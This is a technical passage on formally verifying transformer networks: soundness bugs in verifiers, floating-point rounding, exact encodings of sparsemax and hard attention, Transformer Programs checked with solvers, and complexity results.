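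For each network, they drew random inputs and gave each a random label. For ten of these inputs, they picked a point near the edge of the surrounding ball and assigned it the wrong label. The training then combined two goals:

1. The network should misclassify the planted point, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
2. The network should classify the rest of the ball correctly. Each round of training ran an attack to find new errors and trained on the result. It also reused the perturbations from up to 300 recent rounds, because fixing one error often brought back another.

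They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted point the attacks found. The attacks found none of the 20 points in the two vision transformers. In one of these models, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.0007, while the ball had a radius of 0.2. An attack can easily miss such a small region, so a failed attack also proves little about the competition's queries.

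Marabou's 2023 version reported 9 of the 10 false properties as proven on one vision transformer and all 10 on the other. Its developers suspected that the errors came from Marabou's interaction with the quadratic solver in Gurobi, a commercial optimization package, but the exact cause is unknown.

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned no false verdicts on the vision transformers, but both returned some on convolutional networks with average pooling, where they relied on the same library for their bounds. The library handled correctly only pooling windows that don't overlap, and it returned invalid bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug, but agreement between two verifiers that share code is still weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

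Passing the test is also limited evidence, because a verifier that times out on every query would also pass. A user should check that the tool can prove other properties of the same network. Testing whether a verifier fails to prove true properties requires networks that are robust by construction, which are easier to build with linear attention.

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench, but the benchmark's networks contain only ReLU, convolutional and fully connected layers, so it could not expose an error in a softmax or product bound. ACT did not take part in the competition.

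A simpler test, which needs no special training, is to run the network on random inputs from the set and check that every hidden value lies within the verifier's bounds. ACT includes a check of this kind. In the earlier counterexample to the published GaLileo formula, the claimed lower bound exceeds the true attention weight in half of the score box, so testing a few random scores would have revealed the mistake. Such a test can miss errors that occur only in rare cases.

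### Checking a reported counterexample

Rounding can make even a counterexample hard to check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. A tolerance on the input enlarges the input set, which changes the property being checked. For example, a tolerance of 0.0001 would widen a ball of radius 1/255 by about 2.5%. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the ball.

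Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the tolerance of 0.0001 described earlier applies only to the outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because the ONNX software that computes the outputs also rounds, and a point very close to the boundary could fall on the other side with different software.

The rule does not help with the vision-transformer scores, since no tool reported a counterexample there. Users should also compare the tools' individual answers. In the 2025 results for the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which were scored without any tolerance, NNV reported 190 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 200 queries, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19, but neither was penalized. In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs on this benchmark. NNV's developers say that one of its methods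 gives only probabilistic guarantees, but the results do not show whether that method produced the 190 proofs.

A verifier could also output a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. According to Zhou and colleagues, each existing proof-producing method is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot check the answers of most other tools.

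### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

As with the output softmax, many proofs ignore the rounding in the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers called sound therefore check the wrong model, because they bound the full-precision model instead of the deployed one.

The order of operations matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting the two large numbers first and then adding 1 gives 1. Attention computes many long sums in the query-key dot products, the softmax denominator and the weighted sum of the values. Different hardware or software may add the terms in a different order, so the same model file can produce slightly different logits on two machines.

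The exponential turns an absolute error in a score into a relative error in a weight. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so rounding can move a score by up to 0.125 and change its exponential by up to 13%. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(89) overflows to infinity, and a softmax that divides infinity by infinity returns no valid weight. Most programs prevent this by subtracting the highest score first. Softmax with and without this subtraction is the same function in real arithmetic, so a proof in real arithmetic cannot show whether a program avoids the overflow.

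The verifier's own calculations can go wrong in the same way. Alpha-beta-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so when it computes a lower bound of 0.0000001, the value without rounding might be negative. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. This protects the bound from the verifier's rounding errors, but does not by itself cover a deployed program that uses another number format or order of operations.

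Verifying the program code directly would close the gap, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks. It also warns that common exchange formats hide details such as the number type, so a verifier that reads only the model file may lack information about the arithmetic the final system will use.

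The threshold on the logit margin that guards against rounding in the output softmax can also cover these errors if it is large enough. To choose it, a user can run the deployed program and a 64-bit version on many inputs, record the largest difference between their logit margins, and accept a proof only if its lower bound is well above that difference. This catches fragile proofs but is not a guarantee, because an input outside the sample could produce a larger rounding error.

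## Replacing softmax with sparsemax or entmax and encoding it exactly

The methods so far keep the softmax in the attention layer and bound it. A user who can retrain the network can instead replace softmax with a normalization that a solver can represent without error. One such normalization is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016. It is piecewise linear and can give some keys a weight of exactly zero.

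### Projecting the scores onto the simplex

The attention weights for n keys are n nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. As Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define it, sparsemax returns the point p of the simplex that lies closest to the scores s, which is the point that minimizes

(p_1 − s_1)² + ... + (p_n − s_n)²

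This projection subtracts one threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

p_i = max(s_i − τ, 0)

The threshold is the only number that makes the weights add up to 1. A short algorithm finds it:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k times the k-th score exceeds the sum of the first k scores.
3. Subtract 1 from that sum and divide by k. The result is τ.

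The support is the set of k keys with a positive weight. For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 from the first section, the test in step 2 is 2 > 1 for k = 1, 2.2 > 1.6 for k = 2 and −0.5 > 1.1 for k = 3. Only the last one fails, so the support has two keys and τ = (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3. The weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0), while softmax gives (0.53, 0.35, 0.12).

The third score could rise by 0.8, up to the threshold, without changing any of the three weights, whereas under softmax any rise would change all of them.

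### Why sparsemax is piecewise linear

Take any nonempty set A of keys. Each weight is at least s_i − τ, and the weights in A add up to at most 1, so the sum of s_i − τ over A is at most 1. Rearranging gives

τ ≥ (sum of the scores in A − 1) / (number of keys in A)

The two sides are equal when A is the support, so the threshold τ is the maximum of the right-hand side over all nonempty sets A. There are 2^n − 1 such sets, and for each one the right-hand side is a linear function of the scores. As the maximum of finitely many linear functions, τ is piecewise linear, and so is max(s_i − τ, 0). In the example, the right-hand side is 0 for the first key alone, 0.3 for the first two, 0.03 for all three and negative for the other four sets, so τ = 0.3.

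With two keys, the formula reduces to p_1 = (1 + s_1 − s_2)/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

Sparsemax can be exactly linear over a whole box of scores, whereas softmax is curved over any box, however small. If no score in the example moves by more than 0.3, the first two never drop below the threshold and the third never rises above it, so the weights are exactly (1 + s_1 − s_2)/2, (1 − s_1 + s_2)/2 and 0 throughout the box. The verifier then needs no relaxation or binary variable, just as it needs none for a ReLU whose input never changes sign.

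Sparsemax is also steeper than softmax. Martins and Astudillo show that the difference between two sparsemax weights can be as large as the difference between their scores, whereas for softmax it is at most half as large. In the score box from the section on bounding softmax, with ranges [0, 1], [0, 1] and [−1, 0], the first key's softmax weight lies between 0.21 and 0.67, while its sparsemax weight can be anything from 0 to 1. Training can offset this by producing smaller scores, but ordinary training doesn't require them.

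### Entmax brings back the curve

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed softmax and sparsemax in one family, called entmax, with a parameter α:

p_i = max((α − 1)s_i − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

Again, τ makes the weights add up to 1. Setting α = 2 gives sparsemax, and softmax is the limit as α approaches 1. Every α above 1 can produce exact zeros. The most common choice is 1.5, for which

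p_i = max(s_i/2 − τ, 0)²

For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, the weights are about (0.64, 0.36, 0.002), so the third key just makes it into the support.

The formula is quadratic in s_i and τ together, but τ itself depends on the scores through a square root. With two keys whose scores differ by t, where t lies between −2 and 2, the first weight is

p_1 = 1/2 + t·√(8 − t²)/8

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) notes that the exponent in α-entmax introduces curvature for every α other than 2. A mixed-integer linear program cannot represent a curve exactly, which is also why it cannot encode the exponential in softmax. Sparsemax, the α = 2 case, is therefore the only member of the family that it can encode exactly.

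A solver that accepts quadratic constraints could still represent 1.5-entmax. The encoding would need an auxiliary variable r_i = max(s_i/2 − τ, 0) for each key, with p_i = r_i² and the squares summing to 1. This adds one quadratic constraint per key.

### Encoding the sorting algorithm

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) encodes a whole sparsemax transformer as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), an optimization problem with integer variables whose constraints may multiply two variables together. The encoding follows the threshold algorithm.

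The encoding sorts the scores with a permutation matrix, an n-by-n table of binary variables with exactly one 1 in each row and column. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of scores reorders the scores, and further constraints require the reordered scores ŝ_1 to ŝ_n to be in descending order.

To find the support, they compute for each k

ρ_k = 1 + k·ŝ_k − (ŝ_1 + ... + ŝ_k)

A binary variable d_k must be 1 if ρ_k is positive and 0 otherwise. Two inequalities enforce this:

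ρ_k ≤ d_k,  η − ρ_k ≤ M_k(1 − d_k)

Here η is a small constant such as 0.000001, and M_k is a "big-M" constant, large enough that the second inequality always holds when d_k = 0. The first inequality needs no constant larger than 1, because ρ_1 = 1 and no later ρ_k exceeds 1. If all scores lie between l and u, then ρ_k is at least 1 − (k − 1)(u − l). When this bound is positive, the k-th highest score is always in the support and the second inequality is unnecessary. Otherwise, Liao and colleagues set M_k to the bound's absolute value plus η. In the example, ρ is (1, 0.6, −1.6), so d is (1, 1, 0).

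The threshold τ is the sum of the supported scores minus 1, divided by the number of supported keys. Both the sum and the count vary, so the encoding multiplies τ by the count, which makes the constraint quadratic. Each weight is then max(s_i − τ, 0).

The encoding is slightly inexact because the two inequalities together rule out any ρ_k strictly between 0 and η, so the verifier would miss a counterexample in that tiny range. Setting η to 0 would remove the gap. When ρ_k is exactly 0, the key's score equals the threshold, and both values of d_k give the same τ.

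### One binary variable per key

The sorting is avoidable. A projection onto the simplex has optimality conditions that identify it completely, and *Aggregate to Adapt* (2025), a paper on graph neural networks, writes them out for sparsemax:

p_i = s_i − τ + μ_i,  p_i ≥ 0,  μ_i ≥ 0,  p_i·μ_i = 0,  p_1 + ... + p_n = 1

The extra variable μ_i measures how far a score lies below the threshold. Every condition is linear except p_i·μ_i = 0, which requires at least one of the two to be zero. A binary variable b_i can make that choice:

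p_i ≤ b_i,  μ_i ≤ M_i(1 − b_i)

If b_i = 1, then μ_i = 0 and p_i = s_i − τ, which must be nonnegative. If b_i = 0, then p_i = 0 and s_i ≤ τ. In both cases p_i = max(s_i − τ, 0), so the encoding is exact. The largest weight is at least 1/n, so τ is at most the highest score minus 1/n. A valid M_i is therefore the highest upper bound on any score, minus the lower bound on s_i, minus 1/n.

This version has no permutation matrix and no division. The table compares the number of binary variables for one query, leaving out those that a solver adds to the sorting encoding for the final maximum:

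| Keys | Sorting encoding | One binary per key |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 128 | 16,512 | 128 |

Fewer binary variables do not guarantee a faster search, because solving time also depends on how tight the problem is when those variables can take fractional values. The shorter encoding also suits only solvers, because it defines τ through an equation instead of computing it. A bound-propagation tool such as CROWN works through explicit operations and would need separate linear bounds for sparsemax.

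### The products that remain

As *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) points out, sparsemax attention still contains the query-key and weight-value products.

A head with two keys illustrates the effect. Suppose the query, the first key and the first value all equal x, a number between −1 and 1, and the second key and value are 0. The scores are x² and 0, so the first weight is (1 + x²)/2 and the output is

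(x + x³)/2

The output is cubic in x, even though sparsemax is piecewise linear. A mixed-integer linear program cannot represent a cubic function, so Liao and colleagues need a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP).

Fixing all the binary variables still leaves products of variables, whereas for a ReLU network it leaves a linear program. A solver typically encloses each product between planes, like those in the section on text encoders, and splits the variables' ranges until the remaining error is below a tolerance. The encoding is exact, but the solution is exact only up to that tolerance. The worst case remains hard because Ataei's NP-hardness proof for the query-key product also applies to sparsemax.

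The products of variables disappear in some cases, for example when a query attends to keys and values that the adversary cannot change. The scores are then linear in the query, and the output is linear in the weights. This makes sparsemax attention piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program can encode it exactly.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* removes the query-key product. Its "program heads" replace learned queries and keys with a fixed rule that uses token identities and positions to select or weight the tokens attended to. For a given prompt, the weights are constants and the rest of the head is linear. This is a much bigger change than changing the normalization, because the head can no longer learn its attention pattern as a function of continuous inputs.

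### A lane-departure warning system

Liao and colleagues tested their encoding on a small driving task. The input describes the last second of a car's motion in ten time steps, each with 14 features such as speed, distance from the lane's center and time to collision with nearby cars. The network predicts whether the car is about to leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all, and when it will leave. The data come from drone recordings of highway traffic.

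The transformers had two heads per layer. For comparison, the researchers built feed-forward networks of similar size by replacing the attention block with more fully connected layers. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted direction for networks with one layer:

| Layer normalization | Sparsemax transformer | Softmax transformer | ReLU feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.01% | 98.01% | 97.62% |
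| Without division | 98.31% | 97.95% | 97.46% |
| None | 98.34% | 98.21% | 97.68% |

With two layers, softmax scored 0.05 to 0.10 points higher than sparsemax, so switching to sparsemax barely reduced performance on this task. Because the figures are the best results from training, differences this small are weak evidence that softmax is better.

The verified model was the one-layer sparsemax model without the division in layer normalization. Only the last time step could change, and ε limited the sum of the absolute changes to its features. The solver searched for the closest input that changes the predicted direction, which gives the exact safe radius rather than only a yes-or-no answer.

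Even this small problem had about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic constraints. Two heads with ten queries each give 20 sparsemax rows. At 110 binaries per row, sorting and support would account for about 2,200 of the binaries. Using one binary per key would reduce that to 200. It would also reduce the number of quadratic constraints. The model has 200 attention scores and 80 entries in the heads' outputs, so computing attention needs at most 280 quadratic constraints, and most of the rest presumably come from the sorting and the division.

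Two heuristics made the search faster. The first computes a range for every attention weight before solving. A sparsemax weight never falls when its own score rises and never rises when another score rises, so its minimum and maximum occur at the same corners of the score box as softmax's. The resulting ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1. The second heuristic divides the ball into shells and searches the innermost one first, because counterexamples are often close to the original input. If the solver runs out of time in a later shell, the completed shells still prove that a smaller radius is safe.

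The table gives solving times for five inputs with ε = 0.05. Runs stopped after about an hour.

| Method | Mean | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding | 2,367 s | 3,603 s |
| Interval analysis without sparsemax ranges | 1,704 s | 3,605 s |
| Interval analysis with sparsemax ranges | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| Shells of width 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s |
| Sparsemax ranges and shells of width 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s |

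The combination was about ten times as fast as the plain encoding, and the true speedup is probably larger because the time limit cut off some of the plain runs. But shell width matters. With sparsemax ranges and shells of width 0.001, the mean time was 853 seconds and one input remained undecided. Five inputs are too few to say which width is best.

Liao and colleagues compared the transformer with a feed-forward network on 60 inputs, with ε = 0.03. The transformer had the larger safe radius on 26 inputs and the smaller one on 32, with two ties. They also trained five networks of each kind and checked each on 20 inputs with ε = 0.01. The feed-forward networks were robust on all 100 queries, but the transformers were robust on only 69. On the other 31, the nearest counterexample was at an average distance of 0.0041.

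Because the method is exact, these 31 failures are real weaknesses of the networks, not the result of loose bounds. Every transformer in the comparison used sparsemax, whose steeper response might have contributed to the failures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sparsemax from that of attention. Separating them would require an equally precise method for softmax transformers.

The networks had only about 1,600 neurons and one attention layer. Most work on transformers uses over-approximation because, according to Liu and colleagues, exact methods take exponential time.

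### Accuracy in larger language models

A driving model with ten time steps is weak evidence about whether sparsemax works in language models. Early evidence came from recurrent networks with attention. Peters and colleagues changed only the attention in a model that inflects words, keeping softmax at the output. Sparsemax lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.0% with about 10,000 training examples per language, but raised it from 82.6% to 83.1% with about 1,000. For translation, they changed the attention and the output together, and 1.5-entmax did best in all six language directions. Sparsemax did worse than softmax from English to German (20.8 BLEU against 21.9) and about as well between English and Romanian.

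For transformers, the most direct test of sparsemax is by Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *AdaSplash*. They started from two pretrained softmax encoders, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, and trained them on another 2 billion tokens of text. During the first half of this training they raised α gradually from about 1 to its final value. A user could follow the same recipe to convert an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The table gives the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks:

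| Model | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (125 million parameters) | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.0 |
| ModernBERT (149 million parameters) | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.7 |

In document search, ModernBERT scored 0.3 to 3.6 points higher with sparsemax than with softmax on all four test collections, though 1.5-entmax did even better. RoBERTa with sparsemax scored higher than with softmax on three collections and 2.1 points lower on the fourth.

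The modified ModernBERT still uses softmax in the layers that attend only to a window of nearby words, so an exact encoding of sparsemax would not cover the whole model. A user would also have to replace the GELU functions and the standard layer normalization in both encoders.

Larger experiments have mostly used α = 1.5, which does not fit the linear encoding. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *AdaSplash-2*, trained language models with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The outcome depended on how the model represents word positions. RoPE, the usual scheme, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. NAPE gives half the heads no position information and subtracts a penalty for distance from the scores in the other half. The table shows average scores on short tasks, and on the long-context benchmark RULER at 32,000 tokens:

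| Positions | Short, softmax | Short, entmax | Long, softmax | Long, entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 52.5 | 51.2 | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| NAPE | 53.0 | 53.1 | 36.8 | 39.4 |

Replacing softmax with entmax and changing nothing else may therefore reduce accuracy. Switching to NAPE does not make verification harder, because both schemes are linear once the positions are fixed.

Plain entmax also struggles on inputs much longer than those in training. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained models with 420 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At about 8,000 tokens, the softmax model found a hidden passkey 11.4% of the time, the 1.5-entmax model 21.6%, and an adaptive version of entmax 99.8%. The adaptive version multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the sequence length and the input, computed with smooth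 functions built from exponentials. The version that works best on long texts thus reintroduces the exponentials that sparsemax was meant to remove, and adds another product of varying quantities.

Exact zeros also help most on long inputs. When generating text, *EntmaxKV* (2026) skips keys that are likely to get zero weight. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, its entmax model predicted text better than softmax models with much larger budgets. In the sparsemax version of ModernBERT, about 99% of the attention weights outside the windowed layers were zero. But a verifier can drop a key only if its weight is zero for every input in the set. If the score ranges are narrow enough to prove this, the verifier can remove most of the binary variables before the search begins. Loose bounds on the query-key products widen those ranges, so the variables remain.

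## Training and verifying transformers with hard attention

Hard attention gives all the weight to the key with the highest score. Sparsemax does this only when the top score exceeds every other score by at least 1. Hard attention discards information that softmax keeps, but it removes the multiplication of weights by values, which sparsemax keeps.

### Two ways to handle ties

Suppose a query's scores for four keys are (3, 7, 4, 7). Leftmost hard attention picks the first of the tied keys, so the weights are (0, 1, 0, 0). Bollig uses the same rule to choose a class when two logits tie. Averaging hard attention splits the weight equally between the tied keys, so the weights are (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Softmax approaches these averaged weights as the scores are scaled up by a common factor. Multiplying all four scores by 10 already pushes the first and third softmax weights below 10^−13.

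### What hard selection removes and what it leaves

Under leftmost attention, once a verifier establishes that key j is selected, it can take v_j as the output. In the two-key head from the previous section, the scores are x² and 0 and the values are x and 0. Since x² ≥ 0 and ties go to the leftmost key, the head always selects the first key and outputs x, whereas sparsemax outputs (x + x³)/2.

The condition for winning is no simpler than before. Key j beats key l when

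q · k_j > q · k_l

which is quadratic if the query and the keys both vary. The NP-hardness that Ataei proved for softmax carries over, because asking whether a key can beat a constant score c amounts to asking whether its query-key product can exceed c.

If the verifier can prove that the same key has the highest score for every input in the set, the attention head is linear on that set. Otherwise, its output can jump. For example, if two keys have scores t and 0 and values 1 and −1, the output is −1 for every negative t and 1 for every positive t. With softmax, the output at t = 0.01 would be 0.005.

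These jumps make rounding more dangerous. A threshold on the logit margin can allow for small errors in the logits, but when attention scores are nearly tied, a tiny error in one of them can change the logits a lot. Verification should therefore also prove that each winning score leads by more than the rounding error.

### An encoding with one binary variable per key

A solver can represent the selection exactly, apart from ties. Let b_j be 1 if key j wins and 0 otherwise, let m be the highest score, and let y be one coordinate of the output:

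b_1 + ... + b_n = 1

s_j ≤ m ≤ s_j + M_j(1 − b_j)  for every key j

v_j − N(1 − b_j) ≤ y ≤ v_j + N(1 − b_j)  for every key j

If b_j = 1, the second line forces s_j to equal the highest score, and the third forces y to equal v_j. If b_j = 0, the constants M_j and N loosen the constraints for key j so that they have no effect. A valid M_j is the highest upper bound on any score minus the lower bound on s_j. A valid N is the highest upper bound on any value minus the lowest lower bound on any value.

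At a tie, these constraints let the solver pick either key. Enforcing the leftmost rule would require a small constant like the η in the sorting encoding for sparsemax, which would exclude some real inputs. Allowing both choices is safe because the proof then covers both leftmost and rightmost attention, and the user can run any counterexample on the real network to check it. The proof does not cover averaging attention, which outputs 0 at the tie in the example above, a value neither choice produces.

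Only the scores can make this encoding quadratic. They are linear in two useful cases:

- *The query is fixed.* Each score is then linear in its key. The values may vary too, whereas sparsemax would still multiply varying weights by varying values. The head fits in a mixed-integer linear program.
- *The inputs are discrete.* If each word comes from a finite list, the verifier can compute the first-layer score of every pair of candidates in advance and store it as a constant.

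Vectors in later layers still come from a finite set, because leftmost attention copies one vector instead of mixing several, but this set grows quickly with each layer. Suppose there are 10 words, one head per layer and no information about position. After one layer, each position holds one of at most 110 vectors, since each of the 10 words can combine with any of 10 attended words or with none. The limit is 12,210 after two layers and about 149 million after three.

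### Training when the gradient is zero

Training adjusts a network by following gradients, and argmax has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. With scores (3, 7, 4, 6), raising the last one to 6.5 changes no attention weight, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether raising it further would help. Training therefore still updates the value matrix, but not the query and key matrices. There are three common remedies, which users can combine.

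A straight-through estimator computes the output with the hard attention weights but uses the gradient of softmax for the update. The network runs during training exactly as it will after deployment, but the gradient is that of a different function and can point in the wrong direction.

Gumbel noise makes the selection random. For each key, the training program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln u) to the score. The probability that a key then has the highest score equals its softmax weight, so in this example the second key is selected about 70% of the time and the fourth about 26%. Training therefore also uses keys that do not yet have the highest softmax weight.

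The last remedy is to train with softmax, dividing the scores by a temperature that falls during training. As the temperature falls from 3 to 1 to 0.1, the second key's weight rises from 0.43 to 0.70 to 0.99995. Every key therefore receives a gradient early in training, and attention is nearly hard by the end.

The final switch to hard choices can still sharply reduce a network's accuracy. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes a network for adding numbers that, partway through training, got 90.50% of complete answers right with soft choices, while the discrete program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16% right. Users should therefore measure accuracy on the hard network, which is also the one to verify.

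### Transformer Programs

The network in that example is a Transformer Program, a design that Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) introduced in *Learning Transformer Programs*. Earlier researchers had written programs by hand and compiled them into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues instead trained a transformer under constraints that allow it to be translated exactly into Python.

Each position stores a set of named variables, each with one of k values. An attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. It uses a learned table instead of a query-key product to assign one matching key value to each query value. The head copies from the nearest position that matches, or from the first position if none does. Other heads count matches, and the feed-forward layers are lookup tables with two inputs.

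During training, all of these choices are probabilistic. Friedman and colleagues used Gumbel noise and lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01, then kept the most likely option for each choice.

The best programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and checking parentheses, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 symbols. They scored 98.4% on a counting task and 75.7% on ranking symbols by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

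The results on ordinary text were closer. The table gives the F1 score for finding names in news articles and the accuracy for the other tasks. The baseline processes words without attention.

| Task | Transformer Program | Standard transformer | Word baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news | 76.1 | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| Question type | 85.6 | 88.6 | 74.8 |
| Movie reviews | 77.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Subjective or objective | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
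| News topic | 90.8 | 91.7 | 89.6 |

On the review and subjectivity tasks, the baseline does about as well as either network, so they barely test attention. The comparison also doesn't isolate hard attention, because Transformer Programs restrict the rest of the network too.

Training seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy on algorithmic tasks. A two-layer program can reverse a string perfectly, but programs trained from random starting weights got only about 24% of symbols right. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention tables and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%. When they also trained the second layer's attention table, accuracy fell to 40% or less.

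### Checking learned programs with a solver

Lee and colleagues used an existing tool that translates a Transformer Program and its specification into constraints for Z3, a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. The solver searches for an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. They accepted a counterexample only after running the Python program on it.

One program had to report how often each symbol occurs in its input. It answered every sampled test correctly, but the solver found that the program failed on an input of seven 4s. It counted seven but answered six, because no training example had required the answer "seven" and the output layer had no label for it. Another network of the same design failed on 42 inputs, all containing a symbol that occurred six or seven times.

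Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts and retrained five networks. They then ran each network on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six, and every answer was correct. Testing every input proves that the networks are correct on this domain and avoids the risk of a mistake in translating them to constraints. Lee and colleagues report that the computation required for verification limited their correctness checks to small domains.

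Most of the other programs made too many errors to be worth proving correct. For ranking symbols by frequency, 82.9% of output symbols were right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For addition, 75.1% of output symbols and 2.7% of complete answers were right, and changes to the training data later raised complete-answer accuracy to 76.3%.

### Proofs for inputs of every length

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) prove properties for strings of any length. They search directly for a program in C-RASP rather than starting from a trained transformer. C-RASP is a small counting language that theorists have linked to what softmax transformers can learn. The result is therefore evidence about verifying discrete programs, not about hard attention.

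A C-RASP program is a list of rules that produce a truth value or a count at each position. Four rules recognize balanced brackets:

1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Report a violation if the second count exceeds the first.
4. Accept if there has been no violation and the two counts are equal.

The search uses a method called simulated annealing and trains on 80% of a set of 1,000 labeled strings of up to 100 symbols. It repeatedly changes one rule at random and scores the new program, with a large penalty for each misclassified string and smaller penalties for unused rules and length. It always keeps an improvement, and sometimes keeps a worse program to avoid getting stuck. The probability of keeping a worse program falls as the search proceeds, apart from periodic increases.

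For the proof, Jiang and colleagues translate the program into Lustre, a language for embedded controllers that process an endless stream of inputs. A count becomes a running total that increases by 1 whenever the condition holds. The model checker Kind2, which relies on solvers such as Z3, then tries to prove a statement about every possible stream. It can show that two programs accept the same strings, that one accepts only strings the other accepts, or that a program accepts every string. If the statement is false, Kind2 returns a counterexample. No algorithm can settle every such question about C-RASP, so some runs may never finish.

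They tested 18 languages with a limit of 300 seconds. The printed programs have between 2 and 20 rules.

| Task | Languages solved | Total proof time |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the examples, with no proof | 13 | – |
| Find a small program equivalent to a given one | 15 | 10 to 91 s |
| Fit the examples and accept only strings that a given program accepts | 11 | 6 to 48 s |

The first row gives the number of languages with 100% accuracy on both the training and test strings. In the other two tasks, each failed proof adds a new example to the next round of the search. As theory predicts, the search failed on languages that C-RASP cannot express. For the language of strings with an even number of a's, it reached only 83% accuracy on the training examples.

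Each proof establishes equivalence only to the program given as the specification, and at least two of the printed programs do not match their descriptions. The one for "at least one a" tests for b, and the one for "at least as many a's as b's" reverses the comparison. These may be printing errors, but a proof of equivalence to a wrong specification would not reveal the mistake.

Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on many of the same languages, and training took up to 49 minutes each. For even-length strings of a's, the transformer reached 69% accuracy on lengths up to 50, while the search found a program with 100% accuracy in under two seconds. The proofs about the programs do not apply to these transformers.

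### What an exact verifier can decide in theory

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves exactly what transformers with one kind of hard attention can compute. A star-free language is a set of strings built from single letters with union, concatenation and complement, but without an operator for unlimited repetition. The repetitions of "ab" form a star-free language because they are the strings that start with a, end with b and never contain aa or bb, but the even-length strings of a's do not form one.

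The theorem assumes that the network has no position embeddings, that each head picks a single key, leftmost or rightmost, and that a mask can restrict a position to keys strictly before or strictly after it. If positions can also attend to themselves, as in standard transformers, the network can no longer distinguish "ab" from "aab". Adding position embeddings that take finitely many values enlarges the class. Yang and colleagues state that the results do not apply to softmax.

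This description helps a verifier because every star-free language can be defined by a formula in linear temporal logic, which expresses statements about sequences. Algorithms can decide whether at least one string satisfies such a formula, so a verifier can in principle check all input lengths at once.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that deciding whether one of these transformers accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst case requires memory exponential in the size of the network. Checking whether two of them accept the same strings is equally hard. The proof constructs small transformers that check the steps of a huge binary counter. For a counter of size n, the network grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, or over four billion for n = 5. Trained networks may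 never contain such counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot contain them.

Averaging attention is even harder to verify. Leftmost attention only copies vectors, so its values come from a finite set whatever the input length. An averaging head that attends to m tied keys gives each a weight of 1/m, so it can produce infinitely many values. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one string. Their theorem assumes position embeddings containing the position i and the sum of the numbers up to i, and scores that pass through a small ReLU network. It holds even if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

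The table lists the assumptions behind each result on whether a transformer accepts at least one string. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time.

| Attention | Assumptions | Input length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost or rightmost | masks, no position embeddings | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Leftmost only | keys strictly before the query, no position embeddings | unlimited | in NEXPTIME |
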